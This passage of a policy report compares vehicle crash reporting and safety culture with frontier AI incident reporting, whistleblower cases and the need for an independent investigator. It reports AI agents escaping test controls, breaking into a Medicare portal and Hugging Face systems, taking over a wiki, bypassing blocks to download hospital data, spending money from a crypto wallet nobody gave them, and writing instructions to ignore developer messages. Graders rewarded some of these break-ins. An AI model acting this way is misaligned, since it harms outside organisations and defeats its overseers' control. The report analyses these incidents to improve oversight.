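Holding back a model deprives people outside the company of its benefits. Project Glasswing's partners used Mythos models to secure important software, and Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 sped up parts of its drug design work about tenfold. Waiting for a more precise biology filter would have delayed Fable 5's public release by weeks or months. Instead, Anthropic blocked almost all biology at first and let people use the model for everything else.

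Releasing a model in stages can also produce safety evidence that no laboratory test would. OpenAI's evaluations missed the sycophancy in GPT-4o, but two days of ordinary use made it obvious. The company concluded that its tests would never catch everything and that real-world use helps it find subtle problems.

However, each stage reveals only some kinds of harm. OpenAI had already run a small trial with real users, but it was misleading because it measured what they liked. Restricting Mythos Preview to trusted defenders reduced the danger, but Anthropic learned less about how criminals would try to misuse it. The system card says the company's bug-hunting programme and its intelligence on attackers would continue to rely on models that were already public.

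A staged release is also safer if the developer decides beforehand what would make it pull back, as NHTSA's consent order required Cruise to do. Anthropic's launch announcement for Fable 5 explains how the company planned to widen access and reduce false alarms, but it does not specify any result that would lead the company to withdraw the model.

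## What should AI developers report after an incident, and to whom?

On 19 June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into a website belonging to Australia's Medicare programme. OpenAI told the responsible agency 83 days later, whereas a US vehicle company must report a serious crash within five days. The new AI laws in California, New York and the European Union deal mainly with far worse events, and the Medicare break-in probably did not meet their definitions. NHTSA's order for vehicles is a better model in one respect, because it requires companies to report certain plain facts without first deciding how dangerous they are.

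### Crash reports under the Standing General Order

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028. It covers crashes on public roads in which an automated driving system or Level 2 driver assistance was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. A company must report such a crash within five calendar days if someone died or went to hospital, if a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or if an air bag deployed. If the car had an automated driving system, the five-day deadline also applies when a vehicle was towed away.

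Companies report less serious crashes of automated driving systems once a month. These reports cover crashes that likely caused more than $1,000 of damage. They also cover crashes with less damage if the automated car was the only vehicle involved or hit something else. NHTSA set these limits to filter out many cases in which another driver bumped into a stationary automated car.

The reporting period starts when the company has notice of a crash. NHTSA defines notice broadly to include a news story, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit, whether or not the company has verified it. *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA's latest defence of these rules, explains that the agency wants reports while the evidence is fresh and wants to spare companies "subjective judgment calls" about what qualifies as a crash.

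Deadlines were tighter in 2023, when Cruise had one day to file its first report and had to update it on the tenth day. NHTSA has since dropped both requirements. A company now files an update by the 15th of the month after it learns something materially new, so it can wait until 15 November to report a fact it learns on 1 October. Cruise would probably have broken the current rules too, because a company must supply any relevant information it has when the first report is due, and Cruise's staff knew about the dragging within hours.

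NHTSA publishes the reports, but companies can ask it to keep parts of three fields confidential: the version of the automation, whether the car was inside its permitted operating conditions, and the narrative. The narrative exception matters most, because that field is where a company would describe a car driving on with a person underneath it. To redact part of the narrative, a company must mark the specific words and justify keeping them confidential.

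When NHTSA consulted on the order in 2026, most of the 14 comments supported it but asked for changes, and the agency made none. It declined to require reports of near misses, total mileage or independent verification, mainly because of the extra work and delay. It expects 110 companies to file about 9,600 reports a year, with each report taking roughly two hours. NHTSA also plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. In May 2026 it was asking the White House budget office to reinstate approval for the reports. Companies need not answer a federal request for information that lacks this approval.

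California requires companies testing automated cars there to report collisions within ten days and their total automated miles every year, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026). NHTSA does not collect the mileage.

### Tesla's late reports

NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla with a notice dated 19 August 2025, *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements*. Tesla had reported crashes several months or more after they happened. According to Claims Journal, the company blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

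In October, NHTSA followed up with a letter, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), that listed more than 100 such reports. The agency asked when Tesla first had notice of each crash and how its staff had found it. Tesla had attributed some reports to an "Internal Data Process Review", and others to a data privacy request or to the NTSB. NHTSA also asked about system outages, communication faults in the cars and whether Tesla had finished searching its older data. It asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people and had been covered by a newspaper. The answers were due on 21 November 2025.

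If a reporting deadline runs from the time a company learns of a crash, there is no deadline when the company's systems miss the crash and nobody else mentions it. NHTSA looks for missing reports by checking police records, complaints and the news. Road crashes usually have witnesses, but there may be none when an AI agent breaks into a server, so unreported AI incidents could be harder to find this way.

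### What the AI laws cover

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first two are unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model, but only if they cause death or bodily injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which broadly means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

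New York's RAISE Act will cover much the same events with a shorter deadline. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The EU's AI Act has applied to providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Providers whose models pose a "systemic risk" must report serious incidents without undue delay. The specific deadlines come from the code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. The code allows 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. A company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. Fortune (2026) wrongly attributes the 2-day and 15-day deadlines to Article 55 of the Act.

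| Rule and status | What companies report | First deadline | Recipient | What the public sees | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing General Order (current version since June 2025) | Crashes with automation engaged shortly before | 5 days after notice if serious; otherwise monthly | NHTSA | Individual reports, with limited redactions | Up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million |
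| California's vehicle testing rules (in force) | Collisions, and yearly mileage | 10 days | Department of Motor Vehicles | Collision reports and mileage | Penalties for non-compliance; the state can also suspend permits |
| SB 53 (since January 2026) | Four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour cases, a suitable authority such as the police | Anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 | Up to $1 million per violation |
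| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as SB 53 | 72 hours | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | Yearly report by that office | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act and code of practice (in force) | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days under the code | The Commission's AI Office | No routine publication | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

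The AI laws carry large penalties, but the public learns much less under them than it does from NHTSA. In September 2026, for example, the Commission confirmed to journalists that it had received a report from OpenAI but would not say when it arrived, so outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had met a deadline.

Fortune also wrote that no US legislation required OpenAI to disclose such incidents. This is probably right about the cases OpenAI has published, since none of the accounts mentions a death or an injury, but as a general statement about AI it overlooks SB 53.

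### OpenAI's published cases

OpenAI's disclosures began in July 2026, when the company said that models it was testing had escaped their intended controls and broken into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI later conceded that "some early signals" could have triggered an earlier response, according to another report by Fortune (2026). Two members of Congress asked the company whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them, Pat Ryan, said OpenAI refused to answer.

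In at least one other incident, OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki and used it as a message board. OpenAI confirmed this in September, and Reuters reported that its leaders had known for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The same article notes that the EU code's categories of security breach and serious harm do not clearly fit agents taking over a wiki. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had considered the case similar to examples of misalignment, or unwanted behaviour, that it had already shared. OpenAI added that neither it nor the wider field had a clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

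On 16 September, OpenAI published six more cases and a procedure for disclosing future ones, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). Any employee can flag a case, and safety staff then assign it to one of three tracks. OpenAI promises to publish within six business days if a case is ready, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, which will generally involve third parties, take longer. Employees who disagree with a decision not to disclose a case can appeal to senior leaders.

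By 16 October the total was 19. Most of the cases dated from May or June, but OpenAI discovered or disclosed them only months later, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). In one, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website after bypassing the controls that had blocked it. In another, which happened on 26 June and which OpenAI noticed in September, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and used the money in it to complete a task.

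These accounts contain evidence that crash investigators seldom have. OpenAI keeps the reasoning that its models write down as they work, and in the wallet case the model questioned whether it had permission before deciding that the funds were "effectively abandoned". The hospital case also showed that an automated grader, a second model that scored the first one's answers, did not consistently penalise the break-in, so training could have rewarded it. Developers should have to preserve the agent's instructions, its written reasoning, a log of the tools it used and the grader's scores, because anyone investigating such an incident would need them all.

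One of the September cases shows how hard SB 53's fourth category would be to apply. OpenAI found 27 summaries of an unreleased model's work in which the model had written instructions, including directions to ignore messages from the developer. A lawyer could plausibly argue either way on whether this demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the developer is the first to decide.

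### The Medicare break-in

The best record of any of these incidents is the almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament in November. The dates below are from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent broke into the Medicare statistics portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team had documented the incident |
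| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff noticed the email |
| 15 September | They confirmed the vulnerability |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learned of it |

OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, then turned to the portal, where it found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records. The delay still angered the prime minister, Anthony Albanese (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

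For up to 54 days, OpenAI seems not to have known what its agent had done. It found the break-in while reviewing "billions" of past training and evaluation runs. It then took at least 29 more days to tell Services Australia.

Cruise's delay was different because its staff had known about the dragging since the first morning and still took 32 days to describe it in a legally required report. The published timeline for OpenAI includes nothing like Cruise's internal messages or its admission to prosecutors. OpenAI may have spent the 29 days confirming details or working through many other cases, or it may have given the matter a low priority. Its eventual email set out the main facts.

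If the break-in had been reportable, a deadline would have shortened only the second part of the delay. SB 53's 15-day deadline, counted from 12 August, would have fallen on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI sent its email. The RAISE Act's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 15 August. Neither would have helped OpenAI discover the break-in sooner, which requires monitoring agents while they run, including during training. OpenAI says it has now extended its monitoring to all such work and blocked models from accessing the live internet during training and evaluation.

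The recipient mattered too. OpenAI emailed an address meant for security tips from the public at 2.42 a.m. Australian time. Staff found the email almost 36 hours later, and the news took nine days to reach Australia's AI Safety Institute. A developer should therefore contact the affected organisation through a channel monitored around the clock, and tell a national authority with technical staff at the same time. It can inform the public after the organisation has fixed the security hole. OpenAI's slower track for cases involving third parties is reasonable if it applies only to publication, because private notice needs to be fastest in those cases.

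### A simpler trigger

NHTSA avoids arguments about danger by listing outcomes that anyone can recognise, such as a deployed air bag. An AI rule could similarly require a developer to report if its model entered someone else's computer system without permission, spent money or published data without authority, or disabled the software monitoring it. These events are easier to establish than a materially increased catastrophic risk.

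The vehicle order's two reporting deadlines would also work well for AI. A developer would have to report an event that affected outsiders within days, but could include one it contained inside its own systems in a monthly report. The rule would need an exception for tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, because otherwise a developer that looks hard for problems would have the most to report.

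Filling in the forms would take little time. At NHTSA's estimate of two hours per report, OpenAI's 19 cases would have taken one person about a week, although investigating them must have taken far longer. The larger risk is that better monitoring could turn up thousands of trivial cases and make the serious ones hard to find. NHTSA had a milder version of this problem with minor collisions and responded with the $1,000 threshold.

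### Incidents per mile

A list of incidents cannot show whether a technology is becoming safer, because wider use usually brings more incidents. Abraham and colleagues tested how misleading such a list can be. They studied automated cars because California publishes both collisions and mileage, a combination they found nowhere else in AI.

The researchers studied 75 incidents from July 2014 to February 2025 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mainly from news stories. The mean delay between an event and its reporting was 170 days, though a few very late reports probably raise that average a great deal. If the delays follow a log-normal curve, as such data often do, the study's fitted values imply a median of only about 17 days. Both figures measure how long incidents took to become public through the press, so they are not comparable with the time OpenAI took to notify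 Services Australia.

The researchers compared the database with the collisions that companies had to report to California from 2019 onward. The database recorded at most 4 incidents in a month, while the state recorded as many as 22. The two series were only weakly correlated (0.12, where 1 is a perfect match). The researchers also used each series separately to judge which phase the problem was in each month, such as rapid expansion. The two sets of judgments agreed 15 per cent of the time, compared with about 10 per cent expected by chance.

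Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents in the database was roughly flat, but incidents per million automated miles driven in California fell by 0.023 each month. Abraham and colleagues attribute the number of incidents to growing deployment rather than worsening safety.

Their data support that conclusion only weakly. If there were no real trend, chance would produce a slope at least that steep about 27 per cent of the time. The 75 incidents also seem to include crashes outside California and crashes of Teslas using driver assistance, and the state's mileage covers neither. The study is more convincing on the narrower point that a count of incidents alone cannot distinguish growing use from growing danger.

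For AI agents, the closest equivalent to mileage might be the number of tasks they attempt. OpenAI's review found nineteen cases among billions of runs, but that rate may understate the risk, because the review may have missed some cases and many of the runs may have given the model no way to reach an outside system. A more useful rate would count only the runs where the model had that access.

Comparisons between developers are even less reliable without a common duty to report. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list kept by the outside evaluator METR, includes 21 cases from recent Anthropic system cards and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. That difference may reflect how much each company had published more than how its models behave. METR also warns that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report. Even where the law requires reporting, raw totals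 can mislead, and NHTSA notes that its own figures can count one crash twice.

### An independent investigator

After an incident is reported to the authorities, someone has to find out why it happened. In 2016, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board, modelled on the NTSB. News reports are a poor substitute for an investigation, as the AI Incident Database shows. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) examined 962 incidents in the database and found that very few had received a public response from the developers or users of the AI systems. The figure was only 5.8 per cent for incidents added since the database's editors began recording responses. Media accounts also generally lacked the technical detail that engineers would need to avoid the same mistake.

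Richards and colleagues call the Tempe crash an exception. Official investigators published so much about it that another researcher could identify 24 separate sources of risk, including organisational and cultural ones.

The risk that an investigator would expose companies' trade secrets seems manageable, since Uber's engineers took part in the NTSB's Tempe investigation and the board still published detailed timelines of how the software behaved. Security is a harder problem for AI, because a full account of how an agent got into a server also shows other attackers how to do it. An investigator could publish the organisational causes promptly and withhold the technical method until the affected organisation had repaired its system. It would also have to protect the logs it collected, since attackers would want them.

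A company that expects a lawsuit also has reason to write less down. An investigator of AI incidents could have the same protection as the NTSB, whose conclusions cannot be used in damages suits, although the underlying facts can. Extending that protection to the facts would go too far, because people harmed by an AI system would then struggle to prove their case.

The United States has already tried a weaker version of such a body for hacking. The Cyber Safety Review Board, created in 2022, examined major breaches and published its findings, but it could not compel companies to give evidence. The Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025. A new body would need its powers and independence written into law. It would also need an arrangement with other countries, because the Medicare break-in involved an American developer and an Australian victim. Aviation has a workable rule,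 under which the country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation and the country that built it takes part.

Such a body would probably investigate only a few incidents a year. The NTSB had opened just four cases on automated driving systems by April 2026. A body investigating AI incidents would have to choose the cases others could learn the most from, and leave routine reports to a regulator.

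### Confidential reports of near misses

The aviation industry also learns from near misses. Since 1976, pilots, controllers and other staff have been able to report mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the aviation regulator. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares a report. Someone who broke a rule by accident and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty.

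For AI, a near miss might be an agent that tried to copy data out of the company but was stopped by a monitor. Reports of such cases would show how often the last layer of protection was needed, and could spread knowledge between rivals that would not otherwise share it. Some evidence suggests that confidentiality helps. Companies taking part in a METR assessment in early 2026 shared two incidents on condition of anonymity.

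NHTSA rejected near-miss reporting for cars because of the burden, and the same objection applies to AI if every blocked action counts as a near miss. A voluntary system avoids most of that burden, but the number of reports would depend on how willing people were to file them, so nobody could use it to measure risk. Reports may also be hard to keep anonymous, because there are so few frontier developers that a description of the model could be enough to identify its maker.

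Confidentiality should end when an incident affects someone outside the company. NASA's system excludes accidents and crimes from its protection, and an AI version should exclude break-ins to other people's computers. Services Australia needed to know that the security hole was in its own server, which it could not have learned from an anonymised summary.

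## What did investigators mean by safety culture, and do AI developers have it?

The NTSB traced all three of Uber's contributing failures in Tempe to an inadequate safety culture. The board judged Uber mainly by practices an inspector could have checked before the crash, such as who was responsible for safety and whether drivers took the required drug tests. The leading AI developers have safety teams and written policies that Uber lacked in 2018. There is much less public evidence that they follow those policies under pressure, and events at OpenAI in 2026 give some reason to doubt that they do.

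### The four parts of a safety management system

The NTSB defines a safety culture as the values, perceptions, attitudes and competencies that reflect an organisation's approach to managing safety. It acknowledges that there is no single definition, and cites a 1993 definition from a British advisory committee on nuclear safety that adds patterns of behaviour. Behaviour is easier to inspect than attitudes. The board examined Uber's safety culture using the four parts of a safety management system (SMS), an organised programme for controlling risk that the US aviation regulator promotes and other transport industries have adopted.

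| Part | Purpose | What was missing at Uber before the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy | Sets out methods, processes and responsibilities | A safety plan, a safety division and a dedicated safety manager |
| Safety risk management | Decides when an activity needs new or different controls | Enough layers of protection for testing an unfinished system on public roads |
| Safety assurance | Keeps checking that the controls work and looks for new risks | Regular checks on safety drivers, although every car had a camera |
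| Safety promotion | Uses training and communication to build safe habits | Rules that each driver signed and supervisors applied consistently |

Uber's self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people, but none of them was solely responsible for the risks of road testing. The safety manager had no experience in safety management and was also the head of operations, so nobody independent could question operational decisions such as the cut to one safety driver per car. The unit did have a list of core values, which the board described as statements of intent. Its only communication with safety drivers about fatigue was a memo sent to their supervisors a month before the crash, which said that tired drivers could go home without being disciplined.

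Uber's policy required drug tests before hiring, at random, on reasonable suspicion and after a crash. The Tempe driver never took one. Her supervisor reached the scene immediately after the crash and could have asked her to take one, but no manager did. A police drug expert who examined her that night found no grounds for a test, and the board ruled out impairment as a factor. The board still treated the missing tests as evidence of a poor safety culture, because they showed that Uber did not enforce its own rules.

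Uber also presented its ban on phones poorly, placing it in a larger policy booklet without having drivers sign it separately, which is the usual practice in the industry. But a signature would hardly have stopped a driver who already knew the rule. The board's case is stronger on supervision. It concluded that Uber's safety culture contributed specifically to the driver's long distraction, and managers who seldom watched the videos had little chance of noticing such a habit.

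### Uber's reforms

After the crash, Uber set up a separate safety department under a new head with long experience in safety management. It moved the operational safety and training teams out of the operations department and made them independent of the people who developed and tested the cars. The new leader of operational safety came from aviation. Each safety driver now signed the phone and disciplinary policies, and Uber gave the board records showing that it was carrying out its drug tests.

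Uber also introduced "concern reporting", which let any employee of the unit report a problem and ask for testing to stop. Its value depended on how managers responded. The board does not report how often employees used it or whether a request ever halted a test.

The board thought these organisational changes might do more good in the long run than the technical ones, but it said only that they began to address the problem. Uber told investigators in May 2019 that a complete SMS would take four to five years. It sold its self-driving unit to Aurora, another self-driving company, in early 2021, before completing the plan. An AI developer that took as long to build an SMS from nothing would release many models before finishing it.

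### Written policies at AI developers

Unlike Uber, which had no one in charge of safety, OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group and a Safety and Security Committee that oversees its work. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, the advisory group judges a model's safety and makes recommendations. Management makes the decision, so the group cannot stop a release by itself. That version also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

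Anthropic and Google DeepMind have similar frameworks. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish one and comply with it, and forbids them from making materially false statements about their compliance. No such law applied to Uber's test programme in Arizona.

Outside assessments mostly measure the quality of these documents. In its *AI Safety Index* of July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, gave Anthropic the best overall grade, a C+, and found that OpenAI was the only company to have published its full whistleblowing policy. The index relied on public information and companies' survey answers, so it could show that a policy existed but not what happened to an employee who used it.

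A written commitment to safety can mean little. Koopman notes that Cruise's website said "Safety never takes a backseat" in June 2023, four months before one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. He proposes a better test of a strong safety culture, which is whether everyone has an incentive to bring problems to management and good reason to believe that management will act. Warnings from OpenAI's staff in 2026 make it possible to partly apply this test to OpenAI.

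### How OpenAI handled internal warnings

Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives to say the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to run as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The employees said OpenAI added no security measures in response. OpenAI said it was committed to safety and acted promptly on reported problems.

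The passage quoted in Marcus (2026), *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, shows that the reporters had seen the messages. Like Robbie Miller's email at Uber, the warnings identified a missing protection in advance. Executives replied to them by putting the schedule first, while the quoted passages of Miller's email include no reply. But the article covers only one exchange, and it can't show how many other warnings the executives acted on or whether the monitoring the two employees wanted would have caught the agents.

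OpenAI missed further signs of trouble closer to the break-in. Its technical report, published in August, described several missed signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments (Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*). Missing these signs was a failure of safety assurance, the part of a safety management system meant to reveal when existing controls have stopped working. A company with a good process for assessing risks before a test can still fail to notice that its controls have stopped working once the test is running.

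OpenAI has since built new monitors. On 29 October it said that in a replay of the Hugging Face incident, they raised an alarm more than 30 hours before the breach (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). That would probably have been enough time to stop the agents if someone had acted on the alarm. But as with Uber's replay of the Tempe crash, the engineers already knew what they were looking for. OpenAI would also need to report how many false alarms the monitors raise in ordinary work, since staff may start to ignore alarms if too many are false.

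OpenAI also asked METR to investigate the incident independently. Uber commissioned an external review too, but it also faced an NTSB inquiry. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, said he was "deeply concerned about the limited scope" of the investigation and complained that OpenAI had not released the agents' logs (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). OpenAI could give the full logs to an independent investigator without publishing them.

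### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had taken part in the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. OpenAI replied the next day that it had dismissed them for a "breach of trust", according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

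OpenAI said that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", in a statement quoted by CBS News in *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct by all three but gave no specifics.

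According to press reports, OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the company suspected the researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert. The dismissals reportedly followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room, which gave the company reason to worry about its secrets.

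Korbak, Wang and Balesni give a different account in their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They write that they believe they never dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They also deny being the source of an article in The Information about model designs that would be harder to monitor, and say the article damaged their work.

Each of them faced a somewhat different situation:

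- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, orally, that it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR. He answered that talking to METR was his job. The letter says OpenAI was still developing its policies for that investigation while he worked on it.
- Balesni was seeking agreement among companies to keep their models' reasoning open to monitoring. The letter says that he kept his managers informed, discussed the work with board members and top executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
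- Wang said the reason she received was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, she had permission for recruiting work, asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it, and told the executive within minutes when she opened a sensitive message by mistake.

The public evidence does not establish who is right. A safety researcher can break a confidentiality rule, and a company can use that breach as a pretext for removing a critic. Disappearing messages make this harder to resolve because they erase the record that could have shown what the researchers shared. OpenAI could help by publishing the rules it says they broke, which would reveal no secrets if the rules are as clear as it claims.

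The dismissals could damage OpenAI's safety culture whatever the company's motive. Employees need to know what they may discuss with an outside evaluator, and the researchers argue that people are now guessing. Wang's case is the most worrying if her account is complete, because it would mean she promptly reported her own mistake and lost her job over it. Others would learn to keep quiet about their own mistakes, which aviation's confidential reporting system tries to prevent.

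The letter also contains evidence in OpenAI's favour, from people with good reason to criticise the company. They write that until that week they could raise safety concerns and disagree openly, and they count the summer's work with outside auditors among their proudest achievements. They ask OpenAI to keep Sam Altman's public promise of 12 September to give independent evaluators continuing access like an employee's. They also fear that the company will use the dismissals as an excuse to cut back METR's work. METR's later access to OpenAI would be a good way to check that prediction.

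### What employees have said publicly

In "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter signed on 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Korbak and colleagues report that 394 of the signatories, about a third, worked at OpenAI, and they credit Wang with coining the term "pacing".

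The letter shows that hundreds of people were willing to sign a call for government help in controlling the speed of their own industry. It is weaker evidence about the culture inside any company, because signing a letter to the government about the whole field was much safer than telling a manager that a particular test should stop. The number of signatures also doesn't show how many employees disagreed or were afraid to sign.

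In November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The companies had struggled to contain or control these models in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

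The Axios report is more direct evidence about internal deployment than the July letter, because it concerns models that the companies already had. But it gives no figure beyond "many employees", and the people who talk to a reporter may be more worried than their colleagues. Widespread fear could be a good sign if staff recognise a danger and argue about it openly, but a bad one if they went to Axios because their managers would not listen. Anthropic's decision later that month to hold back general releases fits the more hopeful reading, at least for that company, though in its public account the company does not say how much its employees' concerns influenced the decision.

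An anonymous survey of all staff would be better evidence. It could cover whether people had seen a safety problem in the past year, whether they reported it, and what happened next. The results would be most informative if an outside body ran the survey and published them every year with the response rate.

### Whistleblower protection

Twenty House Democrats, led by Casar, wrote to Altman on 29 October and called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers". They asked him to promise not to fire people who share safety information, and to keep OpenAI's most capable models paused until independent oversight was in place. The letter contained 11 sets of questions, including what the researchers had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. According to Constantin, the members also wrote that OpenAI's reply to an earlier inquiry had left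 out the two employees' warnings about monitoring.

The researchers may have little legal protection even if their account is correct. SB 53 protects frontier developers' employees who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which could include all three. They must reasonably believe that the company has broken the law's rules on frontier AI, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can then report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company who has authority over them or the power to correct the problem.

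METR and Redwood Research are neither part of the government nor part of OpenAI, so SB 53 does not cover disclosures to them. It also does not cover leaks to journalists. It therefore gives little protection to the outside cooperation that the three describe as part of their jobs. Concerns they raised with their managers might qualify, but they would have to show that raising those concerns contributed to their dismissals. OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons.

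SB 53 also requires large developers to have an anonymous internal channel for such concerns. The company must give monthly updates to the person who raised a concern and quarterly summaries to its officers and directors. An auditor can inspect these updates and summaries, whereas Uber's right to request a halt apparently gave an auditor nothing to inspect.

Since August 2026, the European Union's whistleblower protections, which already covered many other laws, have also covered people who report breaches of the AI Act. In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect reports of substantial and specific dangers, even if the dangers are not catastrophic. Like SB 53, it is aimed at reports to officials and managers rather than to private evaluators.

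A broader federal law has protected car workers for longer. It bars manufacturers, parts suppliers and dealers from punishing employees who report a vehicle defect to their employer or the government. A separate law lets the government pay a whistleblower 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects in a case where penalties exceed $1 million. In 2021, NHTSA awarded more than $24 million to a former Hyundai engineer. Such a reward can compensate someone for a lost career, but it also gives people a reason to wait until a problem is serious enough to bring a large penalty.

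Companies do need to protect some information, because an employee who gives away model designs could help a rival or a hostile government, even if the employee meant well. A workable law could let staff share safety information with approved evaluators bound to secrecy, while still allowing companies to punish leaks to anyone else. Developers could do the same now by writing down what each evaluator may receive, as the dismissed researchers asked OpenAI to do.

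### Can anyone judge a safety culture before a failure?

A sceptic could say that investigators apply the label "safety culture" once something has gone wrong. After a fatal crash, every missed drug test looks like a symptom of a poor safety culture, while a company with the same habits and better luck keeps its reputation. The NTSB's Tempe report is open to this criticism because it examined one company after one death and did not compare Uber's management with that of other developers. It therefore does not show how much a safety department or a signed policy reduces the chance of a crash.

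Most of what the board found was already true the day before the crash. The table lists checks that an inspector could have made then, along with similar checks for an AI developer.

| Question | What a check would have found at Uber in early 2018 | What to check at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Is anyone independent responsible for safety? | The head of operations doubled as safety manager | Whether safety staff report to the managers who set release dates |
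| Do people follow the rules? | No drug test on file for the Tempe driver | Logs showing that monitoring was on during each test of a model |
| Does anyone review the records? | No record of how often managers checked driver videos | The share of alerts that a person examined, and how quickly |
| What happens to warnings? | No formal way for any employee to request a halt | Staff warnings, managers' replies and what later happened to the people who raised them |

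Such checks can be quick. If 10 per cent of Uber's 254 safety drivers had no drug test on file, an inspector who pulled 30 files at random would have had about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one missing test (author's calculation). One missing test might be an oversight, but several would show that Uber was not following its own policy. An evaluator with employee-like access could likewise pick 30 test runs at random and ask for proof that someone was monitoring each one.

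A company can prepare for an inspection by filling in missing forms, more easily if it knows the date and chooses the sample. The external review of Uber recommended periodic, unannounced checks on safety drivers, and the same approach would work for managers at an AI laboratory. The last item in the table would be the hardest to fake, because the employees who sent the warnings would know whether the file was complete.

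## Where does the comparison between vehicles and frontier AI fail?

The comparison is least useful where it depends on waiting for an accident and learning from it. A car company's first serious failure usually hurts one or two people in a place that police can visit, and the company can use its mileage to work out how rare the failure was. An AI developer may have neither advantage. Most of the differences between vehicles and AI don't invalidate the vehicle lessons, but they make them harder to apply. The crash evidence also has weaknesses that would matter even if cars and AI models were alike.

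### Investigations start from failures

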